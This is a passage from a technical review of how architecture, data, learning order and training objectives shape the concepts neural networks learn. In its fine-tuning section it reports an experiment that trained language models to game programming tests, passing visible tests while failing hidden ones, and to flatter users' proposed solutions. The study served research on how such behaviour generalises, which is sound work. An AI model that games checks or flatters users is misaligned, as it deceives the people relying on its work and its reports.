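The law also describes the result of training indefinitely, whereas real training stops. Early on, h is small and each part grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to a × b. In the example with a final score of 0.67, this rate is 25 times higher for shape than for the interaction. If the starting weights are small, shape grows large first and the score comes close to 1. Growth in shape then slows while the interaction continues to grow, and the score falls towards 0.67. This explains how a score can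 rise and then fall, as it did in the convolutional network that Yang and colleagues trained on images of solid objects.

Smaller starting weights raise the peak and keep the score near it for longer, with no upper limit on how long. A network could therefore finish a normal training run with an almost perfect score that would not last if training on the same data continued indefinitely. In small image networks, larger starting weights lowered the peak score, as predicted. These experiments varied the starting weights and the number of layers but not the interaction in the inputs or labels, so they test the law's central claim only indirectly.

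### When two features predict the same label

In most real data, some combinations of features are much more common than others. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen examined what happens when two features always occur together. They generated pictures of objects with various shapes, colours and textures, and trained image networks on labels that two of these features predicted perfectly.

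When two features both predicted the label, the networks favoured one of them. With shape and colour, a linear probe could read colour almost perfectly from AlexNet, a convolutional network, but shape considerably less well. In two layers, shape was even harder to read than before training. With shape and texture, the networks favoured shape. The order of preference matched how easily probes could read the features from an untrained network. The data gave no reason to prefer either feature, so the preference depended on the network's starting state.

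An imperfect correlation had much less effect. When one feature predicted the label perfectly and another was only correlated with it, the representation of the second feature stayed roughly constant until the correlation became quite high. Vafidis and colleagues found a similar pattern for correlated latent factors.

Networks do not always favour the most reliable feature, however. In another experiment, the inputs were strings of ones and zeros. A feature that was hard to compute matched the label 90% of the time, and the reliability of an easy feature varied from chance to perfect. In some cases the networks suppressed the hard feature in favour of an easy one that predicted the label less well. If a network's concepts mirror its data, they do so with a bias towards features that are easy to extract.

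The training task also affects what a network represents. Hermann and Lampinen found that networks trained to name one feature became better at representing it. Other features became harder to decode than in an untrained network, though they could still be decoded above chance. A trained network's representations also resembled those of an untrained network more closely than those of a network trained on a different task. This is some of the better evidence for the strong form of the view, although each network was trained on only one narrow task.

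### Features that are equally useful but unequally represented

When two features predict the same label, a network can ignore one of them. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) prevented this by giving each feature its own output, so the network had to compute all of them. They could then test whether it represented the features equally.

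Their simplest network received 32 binary inputs and was trained to output two features. The easy feature was the value of a single input. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, so changing any one of the four changed the answer. The other 27 inputs were noise. After training, the network output both features perfectly on new inputs.

The researchers then used linear regression to predict every unit's activity in the last hidden layer from the value of one feature, and calculated how much of the total variation across inputs that feature explained. *Representation biases*, a follow-up paper by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one only about 5%. Most units responded to the easy feature, and even units that carried information about the hard feature usually responded more strongly to the easy one.

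The network learned the easy feature almost at once, but that feature's activity kept growing long afterwards, and grew particularly fast while the network was getting better at the hard feature. Learning the hard feature thus made the easy one more dominant.

### Learning order and the many ways to compute a hard feature

The easy feature might dominate because it is simple or because the network learns it first. To separate these explanations, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on one feature until they had mastered it, then added the other. Starting with the easy feature made little difference, since networks learn it first anyway. Starting with the hard feature narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still had the larger share.

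Part of the remaining gap comes from how the researchers measured the hard feature. A network can represent the value of a single input in essentially one way, apart from stretching or rotating it, but it can compute a more complicated feature in several ways. For example, to determine whether exactly one of two inputs is on, it can check that at least one is on and that they are not both on. It can instead check for "first on, second off" and "first off, second on", and output whether either holds. Both methods give the same answer but leave different intermediate results in the network's activity, and a regression on the final answer alone misses much of that activity.

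Lampinen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a separate variable for each of the 16 possible patterns of the four relevant inputs. This captures any quantity that a network could compute from those inputs alone. The two corrections had these effects:

| Training | Counting only the hard feature's value | Counting all patterns of its inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Both features together | Large gap in favour of the easy feature | Gap remains quite large |
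| Hard feature first | Smaller gap, easy feature still ahead | Gap disappears, and sometimes the hard feature is slightly ahead |

For these networks, learning order and the variety of possible methods therefore account for nearly all the difference. The result supports the claim that order matters, because networks with the same final task and accuracy had measurably different representations. The researchers could list every relevant pattern only because they had designed the task, so such an analysis would be difficult for a large model.

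### How common a feature is

To test the effect of frequency, Lampinen and colleagues also trained networks on two easy and two hard features. One feature of each type was present in 50% of the examples and the other in 10%. The networks again computed all four perfectly, but the rare features accounted for a smaller share of the activity than common ones of equal difficulty. The researchers suggest that common features in effect receive more updates, so the network learns them earlier.

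Some of this gap would arise even if the network treated rare and common features alike. A yes-or-no feature produces variation proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of examples in which it is present. This is 0.25 for a feature present half the time and 0.09 for one present a tenth of the time. If both features moved the network's activity by the same distance, the rare one would still explain only 36% as much variation. A smaller share of the variation is therefore weaker evidence that the network underrepresents a feature when the feature is rare than when it is hard.

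### How general these biases are

The preference for simple features also appeared in transformers that classified sequences of letters, although it varied between parts of the network. In the part that produced the answers, features that the transformer had to output earlier accounted for a larger share of the activity. When transformers answered questions about English sentences, features with many possible values, such as which noun was the subject, accounted for a larger share than features with only two, such as singular or plural.

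There were exceptions. Convolutional networks without shortcut connections between layers favoured colour, the easiest visual feature. ResNets, which have such connections, favoured shape in the same task, even though they also learned colour first. The ResNets' preference changed when the pictures contained several objects and the answers had only two options. In the simple networks with binary inputs, one combination of training methods produced a slight preference for the hard feature, but only after very long training. The effects of complexity, frequency and learning order therefore depend on the network and the task, and these factors alone are not enough to predict what a large model will represent most strongly.

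### Changing the data without changing the task

Data augmentation is a common way to make a network's training data more varied. During training, a program randomly rotates, crops, recolours or otherwise alters some of the pictures but keeps their labels. Because the task stays the same, any lasting effect on how the network represents unaltered pictures comes from the altered data.

He, Williams and Harvey measured this effect in networks that classify small photographs, in *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations* (2026). They trained many networks with different kinds and amounts of augmentation and recorded each network's responses to the same 10,000 unaltered test pictures. To compare two networks, they treated the responses as two clouds of points and lined them up as closely as possible by shifting, rotating, reflecting and rescaling them. They used the remaining mismatch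 as the distance between the two networks' representations.

As the amount of augmentation increased, the representations moved along an orderly path. A linear model could estimate how much noise the researchers had added to a network's training pictures, using only the network's responses to clean ones. Different kinds of augmentation moved the representations in different directions, with average angles between pairs of paths ranging from about 60 to 81 degrees. Random directions in such a high-dimensional space would almost always be nearly 90 degrees apart, so the effects of different augmentations probably overlap a little.

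Chance also affects representations. When He and colleagues trained networks from three different random starting points, they found that a small amount of added noise changed the representation about as much as a new starting point did. Noise had a clearly larger effect than the starting point only above a certain level. Slight differences in data may therefore affect representations no more than chance does, while larger ones have a distinct effect.

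These distances do not show which concepts changed. To investigate, the researchers identified the pictures whose representations moved most when training included a few greyscale images. In an early layer, these pictures tended to share simple properties, such as bright background colours or diagonal edges. In the last hidden layer, there was no obvious pattern. The experiment shows that different data produce different representations, but not that they produce different abstractions.

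### How earlier fine-tuning affects later fine-tuning

Developers usually train a language model on a large body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined whether one round of fine-tuning affects how widely a model applies what it learns in the next round.

In their experiments, the researchers trained models to behave in specific ways, such as mentioning goblins in every answer or praising users' proposed solutions. Every training example in a round began with the same system prompt, an instruction that sets the context for a conversation, such as telling the model to be a helpful assistant or to play a particular character. The researchers then compared how often a model showed the behaviour under the training prompt and under other prompts. The difference,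 in percentage points, measures how narrowly the model learned the behaviour. A difference of 60 means the behaviour is mostly limited to the training prompt, while a difference near 0 means it appears about equally often under all the prompts.

An earlier round of fine-tuning without a system prompt made later learning broader in every combination tested. When both rounds taught the model to mention goblins, narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8. Part of this drop is expected, because the first round had already taught the model to mention goblins without a system prompt. Cases where the two rounds taught different behaviours are more informative. Earlier training on goblins reduced the narrowness of later training on flattery from 20.7 to 7.4, although the goblin examples did not teach flattery.

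Zhao and colleagues explain this by how the model represents the prompts. They averaged the model's activity under each prompt and measured how far it was from the average with no system prompt. Across 120 fine-tuned models, behaviours learned under more distant prompts tended to stay narrower, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning on goblins moved the model's activity under other prompts closer to the average with no system prompt. The model then seems to treat the prompts more like a single context, so what it learns under one carries over to the others.

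To test this explanation, the researchers trained the model to respond to ordinary web text the same way with a prompt asking it to act as a playful mentor as it would with no prompt. This reduced the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. They then taught the model to cheat on programming tasks by passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones. Narrowness was about 0, compared with 18.5 without the earlier training. The earlier training also reduced narrowness from 26.0 to 5.6 for flattery, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins.

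These comparisons are between models with and without an extra stage of training, so the models differ in the amount of training as well as in history. To help separate the two, a control experiment gave a model similar extra training involving two unrelated characters, which left the distance for the playful mentor almost unchanged. Narrowness fell to 16.9 for flattery, rose to 26.0 for cheating and hardly changed for goblins. Extra training therefore has some effect of its own, but it does not reproduce the consistent broadening seen when the prompt moves close to the default.

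### Early training and critical periods

If earlier training shapes later learning, some effects of early data might be permanent. A critical period is a stage of development when experience has effects that later experience cannot undo. The term comes from the study of animals, and researchers have applied it to neural networks by analogy.

*The Butterfly Effect* (Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues, 2025), cited by He and colleagues, found that small perturbations early in training can lead networks to distinct solutions. This sensitivity alone does not establish a critical period. An experiment would also have to show that the same perturbation has less effect later in training, and that further normal training does not remove the effects of the early one.

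The networks that learned the hard feature first come closer to meeting the last condition. They later trained on both features and could compute each one, but the early training had a lasting effect on their representations, which differed from those of networks that had learned both features together.

Networks may also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things, as training goes on. The networks in the experiments on learning order still learned their second feature, and the language models that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned twice still learned their second behaviour. But these experiments had only two stages, and a network that learns one task after another for a long time could fare worse. If it lost plasticity, early data would influence its concepts much more than these experiments suggest.

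### Whether a larger share of activity matters

One objection is that the experiments on complexity and learning order show how networks store features, but not what networks can do. A network may compute two features perfectly even if one explains ten times as much of the variation in its activity as the other, because the output layer can easily compensate. For example, if two features that are each "yes" half the time explain 50% and 5% of the variation, the distance between "yes" and "no" is only about 3.2 times greater for the larger one, because variation grows with the square of distance. Output weights 3.2 times larger for the weaker feature cancel the difference.

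The objection is sound in principle. Wentworth's example of a system whose encrypted activity looks like noise has a real counterpart in homomorphic encryption, which Lampinen and colleagues discuss. This technique computes on encrypted data without decrypting it, but it is too slow for many practical uses.

The follow-up paper concedes that the differences in activity reflect real differences between the features, so "bias" may be the wrong word for them. Its main claim is that these differences in activity bias the conclusions researchers draw. For example, researchers often summarise a network's activity by keeping only the few directions along which it varies most. When Lampinen and colleagues kept two such directions, the network could still report the easy feature perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the hard one until they kept at least four. Sparse autoencoders may have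 a similar weakness, since their training also rewards them for reconstructing the features that vary most. This fits the finding by Korznikov and colleagues that most designs recovered little except very frequent features.

A feature's share of activity also affects how easily a disturbance can change the network's answer about it. Lampinen and colleagues calculated the average difference in activity between inputs with and without a feature, and added a multiple of it to the network's activity. This reversed the network's answer about that feature for every test input and left its answers about the other feature unchanged, except when the added change was extremely large. The hard feature needed a much smaller change than the easy one. The same direction worked for every input, which also suggests that the hard feature was abstract despite its small share of activity. The abstraction score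 measures only how consistently a feature is represented, regardless of its share.

The strongest reply to the objection is that a network's representations can bias later learning. The researchers trained new classifiers on the representations of a finished network, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. The classifiers relied on both features equally when both were unreliable predictors, but relied more on the easy one as both became more reliable. When the researchers then made the two features disagree, the classifiers tended to follow the easy one. The original network's accuracy did not reveal this preference, because the network had computed both features perfectly.

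The work on augmentation gives less direct evidence that differences in representation affect behaviour. He and colleagues trained networks with different kinds of augmentation and averaged their predictions. Averaging tended to improve accuracy more when the networks' representations had moved in more different directions. Since averaging helps most when networks make different mistakes, networks whose representations differed more probably also differed more in which pictures they got wrong.

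Some features produce more activity than others, which also complicates the case for convergence between networks. Many measures of similarity give these features more weight. Lampinen and colleagues point out that systems could therefore look alike mainly because they all represent the easiest features strongly, whatever else they compute. They also consider the more optimistic possibility that the convergence reflects real limits on computation and learning.

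## The view that built-in structure and domain knowledge decide what is learned

Any finite set of examples fits many rules that disagree about new cases, so something other than the data must select one of them. Engineers control much of that selection by choosing a network's architecture, objective and starting weights. The third view holds that these choices decide which abstractions a network forms, and that people who understand a field should therefore build their knowledge into the network.

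*Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which a few examples leave many concepts possible. The task has 16 objects, one for each combination of red or blue, square or triangle, big or small, and striped or solid. A concept sorts the objects into members and non-members, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible concepts. Once a learner knows the answer for five objects, 2^11 = 2,048 concepts still fit. Half of them include any given sixth object, so a learner that treats them all as equally likely can only guess whether that object is a member. A learner that favours concepts with short descriptions, such as "blue and striped", will do better if the concepts it has to learn are of that kind.

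Such a preference is an inductive bias, and for a learner that works with probabilities it has an exact definition. After data D, the learner's odds between rules A and B are

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

If both rules fit the data equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1, leaving only P(A) / P(B), which is the learner's inductive bias between the two rules. In an ordinary neural network, this bias follows from the architecture, objective, starting weights and learning rule. Because nobody writes the probabilities into the network, researchers have to infer its bias from its behaviour, for instance from how it extrapolates after a little training on new data.

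The argument shows that a network needs some bias and that engineers can influence it, but not that the bias must contain knowledge of a particular field. A general preference for simple rules is also an inductive bias, and Huh and colleagues use this preference to explain why networks might converge. The dispute is over how much domain-specific knowledge adds.

### Architecture: convolution

Convolution builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in a picture. For example, a filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 into 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, which marks the left and right edges of the bright patch. If the patch moves one pixel to the right, the output becomes 0, 0, 1, 0, −1, with the same marks one place further along.

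A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every pair of input and output positions, so it has to learn to detect edges separately at each position. For a 32 by 32 pixel image and an output of the same size, that takes 1,024 × 1,024 weights, or about a million. A 3 by 3 convolutional filter uses the same nine weights at every position. This sharing only covers changes in position, so convolution does not build in the idea that a rotated or enlarged square is still a square.

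A network with fewer rules to choose from needs less data. Bencomo and colleagues gave randomly initialised networks ten labelled examples and 200 training steps on a task with 16 objects shown as pictures. Convolutional networks reached 84% accuracy and fully connected networks reached 78%.

### The objective: penalties for breaking a physical law

Knowledge can also enter through the loss. Suppose a network must predict the height h of a dropped ball at any time t from only two measurements: 20 metres at the start and 15.1 metres after one second. The straight line h = 20 − 4.9t and the curve h = 20 − 4.9t² both pass through these points, but at two seconds the line gives 10.2 metres and the curve gives 0.4 metres.

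Without air resistance, a falling ball accelerates at −9.8 metres per second squared. Engineers can add this law to the objective:

loss = error on the measurements + λ × average of (acceleration + 9.8)²

Here λ sets how much the law counts. Both candidates fit the measurements perfectly, so the first term is zero for each. The line has no acceleration, so its average penalty is 9.8², or about 96, while the curve's penalty is zero. The training program can compute the penalty even for moments when nobody took a measurement, so the law fills gaps in the data.

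A penalty's usefulness depends on how accurately its law describes the system. If the falling object were a feather, the same term would pull the network towards a wrong answer wherever measurements were missing. The penalty also constrains only the network's outputs, which could fit the law without the network having an internal variable for acceleration. It therefore gives weaker control over abstractions than over predictions.

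### Training on formal languages first

In *Injecting structural hints*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023) trained a language model on strings with one kind of structure before training it on English, Japanese or Basque, so that the structure acted as an inductive bias for the human language. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) called this "pre-pretraining" and asked which formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules) help most.

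They compared four:

| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| One type of bracket, properly nested | ((())) |
| Many types of bracket, properly nested | ([{}]) |
| Many types of bracket, which may cross | ([{])} |
| A string followed by its copy | 123123 |

In the language with crossing brackets, a network can predict which brackets may close by keeping one count per type. After "([{", the round, square and curly counts are all 1. The next symbol, "]", lowers the square count to 0, so another "]" would break the rule. Each count is an abstraction because it has the same value for many strings. Human sentences also contain links between distant words, many of them nested, as when "are" agrees with "keys" in "the keys that the man dropped are mine".

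Hu and colleagues expected a formal language to help models learn English if it had this sort of layered structure and if transformers could learn its rule in a form that also works on longer strings. They trained models with 160 million parameters on each formal language and then on about 665 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of English web text. Models trained first on crossing brackets predicted English best, followed by those trained on nested brackets of many types. Copying did not help at any length of training. The ranking only partly fits the hypothesis, because nested brackets of many types fail the second condition but still did better than the language with a single bracket type, which meets both.

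Several controls suggest that the rule itself matters. Models trained first on random strings did worse than models with no preliminary training. Extra English in place of the brackets helped less than either of the two best languages. Imitations that matched the bracket strings in how often single symbols, pairs or triples occurred, but did not follow the rule, also helped less.

The largest test used a model with a billion parameters. Without brackets, it trained on 1.63 billion tokens of English. When it trained on about 30 million tokens of brackets first, it reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer. The researchers calculated that each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of English.

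The benefit seems to come from parts of the model that it keeps from the bracket training. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information between positions in a text. After the bracket training, the researchers identified the half of the heads that mattered most for brackets. They then trained the full model on English and switched off the other half. The model predicted English better with the remaining heads than with a randomly chosen half or with only the heads that had been switched off.

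Too much bracket training made the models worse at English, and the best amount for crossing brackets was about 500 steps. Even the best bracket language lowered accuracy on some kinds of grammatical judgement. The experiments involved far less text than the trillions of tokens used to train large language models, so the 33% saving may not carry over to them. Because brackets are themselves training data, the method also supports the second view, that what a network is trained on first affects what it learns next.

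### Distilling a prior into the starting weights

McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to transfer an explicit preference for simple languages to a neural network. Their Bayesian model builds formal languages from a few basic operations and gives higher probability to languages that need fewer operations. One such language is "an A, then one or more Cs, then F or B", which includes the strings ACF and ACCB. They drew languages from this model and used them for meta-learning, which adjusts a network's starting weights so that it learns new tasks quickly.

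To see how meta-learning works, suppose a network has a single weight, whose best value is 4 for one task and 6 for another, and that one training step moves the weight halfway to the best value. Starting from 0, the weight moves to 2 on the first task and 3 on the second, with squared errors of 4 and 9. Starting from 5, it moves to 4.5 and 5.5, with a squared error of 0.25 on each. In meta-learning, the error is measured after the step, and the starting weight is adjusted to reduce it, so over many tasks the starting weight settles at 5. McCoy and Griffiths applied this method to an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, for 25,000 rounds, with a new language in each.

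They then tested the network on 56 formal languages. It learned from nearly as few examples as a Bayesian learner, while an identical network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many. The meta-trained network took at most five minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner took up to seven days. When the researchers removed repetition from the basic operations used in meta-learning, the network became worse at languages that require repetition, as expected if the intended bias had been transferred.

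The effect on English was smaller. McCoy and Griffiths trained networks on 8.6 million words that parents had spoken to children and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. Perplexity was 19.66 with distillation and 19.75 without. The distilled network handled long chains of phrases such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen" better. Seeing a sentence also increased the probability it gave that sentence by more, but removing the operation thought to cause this made no difference. The researchers conclude that the effects of a distilled bias are hard to predict outside the kind of data used in meta-learning.

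Starting weights can also make up for differences in architecture. On the task with 16 objects, Bencomo and colleagues used meta-learning to set the starting weights of four architectures. Given ten labelled pictures, all four reached between 93% and 95% accuracy, and the advantage of convolution almost disappeared. But every architecture failed badly on tasks far from those used in meta-learning.

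### Whether the starting weights contain a prior

Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, dispute that the method distils a prior. A prior is a distribution over many hypotheses, and a Bayesian learner weighs it against the data throughout learning. Meta-learning provides a single starting point, and the network then trains on the usual loss. In the example with one weight and a target of 4, a network that starts at 0 is within 0.004 of the target after ten steps, and one that starts at 5 is within 0.001, so the starting point hardly matters by then.

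McCoy and Griffiths limited training on small sets of examples to 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues extended training to 55 passes, the loss on new strings tended to rise as the training loss fell, most clearly for languages in which few test strings had appeared in training. A Bayesian learner would normally resist such overfitting.

They also questioned the measure of success, which considers only the 25 most frequent strings. In one language, each string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 As, the network had a perfect score, but it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to 38 As. With 100,000 training strings, the limit was 45. The Bayesian learner had found the exact rule, which works at any length. Still, the network's correct answers at more than twice the longest training length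 are evidence that it did more than memorise.

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, suggest that meta-learning gives networks useful mechanisms rather than a general preference for simple languages. They found that meta-learning on a single formal language could help as much as meta-learning on 5,000, if that language encouraged the network to develop a mechanism such as a counter. It should be difficult to learn a general preference for simple languages from just one, but not to learn a counter. An imperfect counter would also explain why the network copes with moderately long strings but fails on very long ones. As with the reused attention heads that Hu and colleagues found, prior training seems to supply particular abstractions that later learning can use.

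### The number of layers and the activation function

Some built-in choices contain no knowledge of any field and still affect abstraction. Yang and colleagues extended their law for the final abstraction score to networks with L hidden layers that only multiply and add. As before, let r be the strength of the interaction between shape and colour divided by the strength of shape. If every layer amplifies a given part of the signal by the same factor, the last hidden layer ends with

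r = (r in the inputs)^(1/(L+1)) × (r in the targets)^(L/(L+1))

and the score is again (1 − r) / (1 + r). With one hidden layer, both exponents are ½, which gives the earlier law. As L increases, the inputs count for less and the targets for more.

In the earlier example, r was 0.25 in the inputs and 0.16 in the targets, and one hidden layer gave a score of 0.67. Four layers raise the score to 0.70, and it can't exceed the targets' score of 0.72 however many layers are added. If the labels treat the four combinations as unrelated classes, r in the targets is 1, and going from one layer to four lowers the score from 0.33 to 0.14. Adding layers therefore raises the score only when the targets are more abstract than the inputs. In small convolutional networks trained on images of solid objects, the final score rose with the number of layers, and within an eight-layer network, later layers had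 higher scores.

An activation function transforms the sum of a unit's weighted inputs. ReLU, for example, replaces negative sums with zero. Suppose a unit adds 1 for a square and subtracts 1 for a circle, and also adds 1 for red and subtracts 1 for blue. Its sum is 2 for a red square, 0 for a red circle, 0 for a blue square and −2 for a blue circle, so switching from a circle to a square raises the sum by 2 in either colour. ReLU changes the −2 to 0, so shape still makes a difference of 2 among red items but no longer makes any difference among blue ones.

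Yang and colleagues proved that, in extremely wide layers, the activation function multiplies the score by a factor between 0 and 1. The proof covers erf, which is an S-shaped curve, and the leaky ReLU family, which includes ReLU and variants that shrink negative sums instead of removing them. For ReLU, the formula lowers a perfect score of 1 to about 0.47 when shape and colour are equally strong, the activity is centred on zero and items of the same kind do not scatter.

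The researchers checked this prediction on two large transformers, the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4. Both use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that the proof does not cover. The researchers replaced the GELU just before the point of measurement with a function that leaves its input unchanged. In DINOv3, the abstraction score for shape rose or stayed the same in every layer. In Gemma 4, they tested whether the direction from one language to another was consistent across pairs of words with the same meaning, such as "man" and "hombre". The score rose for all 18 language pairs. Linear probes transferred at least as well for 17 of them, but accuracy rose by only about one percentage point on average.

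In these results, architecture plays a limited role. Layers and activation functions affect how consistently a network encodes shape, but the inputs and targets determine whether encoding shape helps it perform the task.

### Networks compared with monkeys, children and adults

If design choices matter, networks with different designs should differ in how closely their judgements match people's. *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* (Li, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) compared over 200 pretrained networks with macaques, US children and adults, and the Tsimane, an indigenous people of Bolivia. All of them did matching tasks, in which the subject sees one image and picks the option that goes with it. From least to most abstract, the tasks concerned similarity of meaning, the regularity of shapes, and relations between items.

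As the tasks became more abstract, the networks' and monkeys' choices differed more from those of human adults. Yet the networks' internal representations shared structure with those of every human group. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks may resemble an earlier stage of development or evolution rather than a fundamentally different kind of mind. Similar errors are weak evidence for this, since two systems can fail at a task for different reasons.

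How well a network matched people depended on its architecture, its size, how it was trained and whether its training included language. The last two factors concern experience more than built-in structure. Ready-made networks tend to differ in several of these factors at once, so comparing them cannot easily separate the effects. Architecture has some influence even before training, since untrained networks can represent the same images in similar ways.

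### Sutton's argument for general methods

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) makes the best-known case against building in knowledge. He argues that researchers repeatedly put their own understanding of a field into their systems. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and eventually a general method that uses much more computation overtakes it. This happens because computation keeps getting cheaper, so a method designed for a fixed amount of it will look best for a few years and then fall behind.

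The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems based on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Sutton concludes that engineers should build in only methods for discovering structure, not their own ideas about space, objects or symmetry, because the world is too complex for such ideas to capture.

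The essay's example from computer vision supports a narrower conclusion, that a broad assumption true of nearly all pictures can remain useful as computers become much more powerful, while a detailed theory of vision may not. Sutton notes that modern networks have discarded hand-designed edge detectors but still use convolution and certain kinds of invariance. Convolution builds in such a broad assumption, about symmetry in space.

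Language models are also a disputed case. In Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton said that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Rogers (2026) argues in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* that language models work because of the scale of human data, not just computation. If so, people still supply the knowledge, but as text instead of rules.

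The main reply to Sutton is that computation gets cheaper but data often do not. A Go program can generate millions of games by playing itself, but a program that studies a rare disease has data from only a few patients, and a child hears a limited amount of speech. When examples are scarce, many rules fit them no matter how long the computer runs, and a correct assumption can exclude most of those rules.

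The experiments with distilled priors mostly support this reply. In an earlier version of their paper, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) reported the largest benefit for a small network trained on one thirty-second of the English data, where distillation lowered perplexity by about 11%, from 57.4 to 51.2. For the largest network on the full data, the reduction was less than half a percent. But distillation also had little effect when the largest networks had very little data. McCoy and Griffiths suggest that a network needs some English data to adapt a bias learned from formal languages, and that larger networks need more because they have more weights to adjust. Built-in knowledge can therefore reduce the need for data, but knowledge from a different field may take data to adapt.

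## The view that accurate networks can still hold disordered concepts

The loss depends only on a network's outputs, so two networks with identical outputs have the same loss, even if one computes a concept once and reuses it while the other computes it several times in unrelated ways. On the fourth view, ordinary training often leads to this kind of duplication, which is hard to notice when the network is highly accurate.

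### Fractured and unified representations

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes the best-known form of this view, the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured when a network splits one concept into disconnected copies that it uses in different contexts. It is entangled when things that should be independent affect each other, for example when changing a person's hair colour in a generated picture also changes the leaves in the background. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which the network computes each concept once, reuses it wherever it applies, and keeps independent concepts apart.

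The language model GPT-3 correctly counted three pencils, two pens and four erasers as nine things. Given three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten in all three trials. A single procedure for adding would not depend on what was being added. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, but Kumar and colleagues point out that correct answers don't show whether a model has one procedure for adding or enough separate ones to cover every common case.

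In the coloured-shapes example, a fractured concept of shape would lower the abstraction score, but so would an interaction between shape and colour. To find out whether a concept exists in several copies, researchers have to examine how the network computes it, which is easiest in a very small network.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Picbreeder was a website launched in 2008 where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then made random changes to the parents to produce the next generation. Users could publish a picture for others to develop further, and they didn't have to aim for a particular result.

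A separate small network drew each picture. It took a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returned the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produced the whole picture, which therefore shows the network's output for every possible input. Each hidden unit also has one value per pixel, so researchers can view its values as a picture too.

Some units in these networks apply a bell-shaped function, 2e^(−x²) − 1. It has the same value, about 0.56, at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. Later units that receive the horizontal position only in this form must produce the same output at mirrored points in the left and right halves of the picture, so one early unit can make a whole face symmetric.

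Kumar and colleagues took a network evolved on Picbreeder that generates an image of a skull, and rearranged it into standard layers without changing what it computed. They then replaced its weights with random ones and used gradient descent to train it to reproduce the colours of all 65,536 pixels. After 100,000 steps, it drew an almost identical skull. Training did not find the evolved weights, although they were also a possible solution for this architecture.

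In the evolved network, symmetric patterns appeared in early layers and persisted through later ones. Separate units corresponded to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth, and the whole network contained only 24 distinct patterns. The trained network had many more, mostly irregular patches of fine detail that combined into a symmetric picture only in the output layer.

### Changing one weight at a time

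The researchers also varied single weights and redrew the picture. In the evolved skull, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained skull, changing a weight usually broke the symmetry and produced meaningless distortions. Entanglement was clearer in a picture of an apple. One weight in the evolved network swung the stem around the top of the apple without changing the rest, whereas in the trained network a weight that changed the apple's size also changed its stem.

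A network can encode a concept along a direction that involves many units, so examining single units and weights may miss it. Kumar and colleagues therefore redrew the trained network's activity along its directions of greatest variation, but the result looked only slightly more orderly. They also changed many weights at once in random directions, a test that does not depend on how concepts line up with units. The evolved network's skull still changed in meaningful ways, while the trained network's skull was still distorted. These results make it unlikely that the trained network had an orderly representation that was simply not aligned with individual units.

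### Why the path of training might matter

Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the path each network took to the skull. Among the skull's ancestors, left-right symmetry appeared between iterations 20 and 36, then a face-like pattern with eyes and a mouth, and finally the skull, so each new feature built on existing symmetry. Gradient descent reduced the errors in all parts of the picture at once, and the two halves developed separately. Once both halves are correct, merging them would not reduce the loss.

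They suggest that language models face a similar problem. A model trains on text about arithmetic and calculus at the same time, and calculus requires arithmetic that the model has not yet mastered. It may therefore develop a makeshift arithmetic for calculus and keep it alongside ordinary arithmetic.

NEAT may also have contributed, because it starts with small networks and gradually adds units and connections. But Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Woolley and Stanley in which NEAT had to reproduce particular Picbreeder pictures. Its networks had more units and connections than the originals, which suggests that having a fixed target causes some of the harm. The skull comparison cannot separate these causes, since the two networks differed in algorithm, goal, growth and order of learning. The experiments by Lampinen and colleagues changed only the order, so they are better evidence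 that order has lasting effects. But they measured how strongly a network represented a feature, not whether the representation was fractured.

### Wiring as a rival explanation

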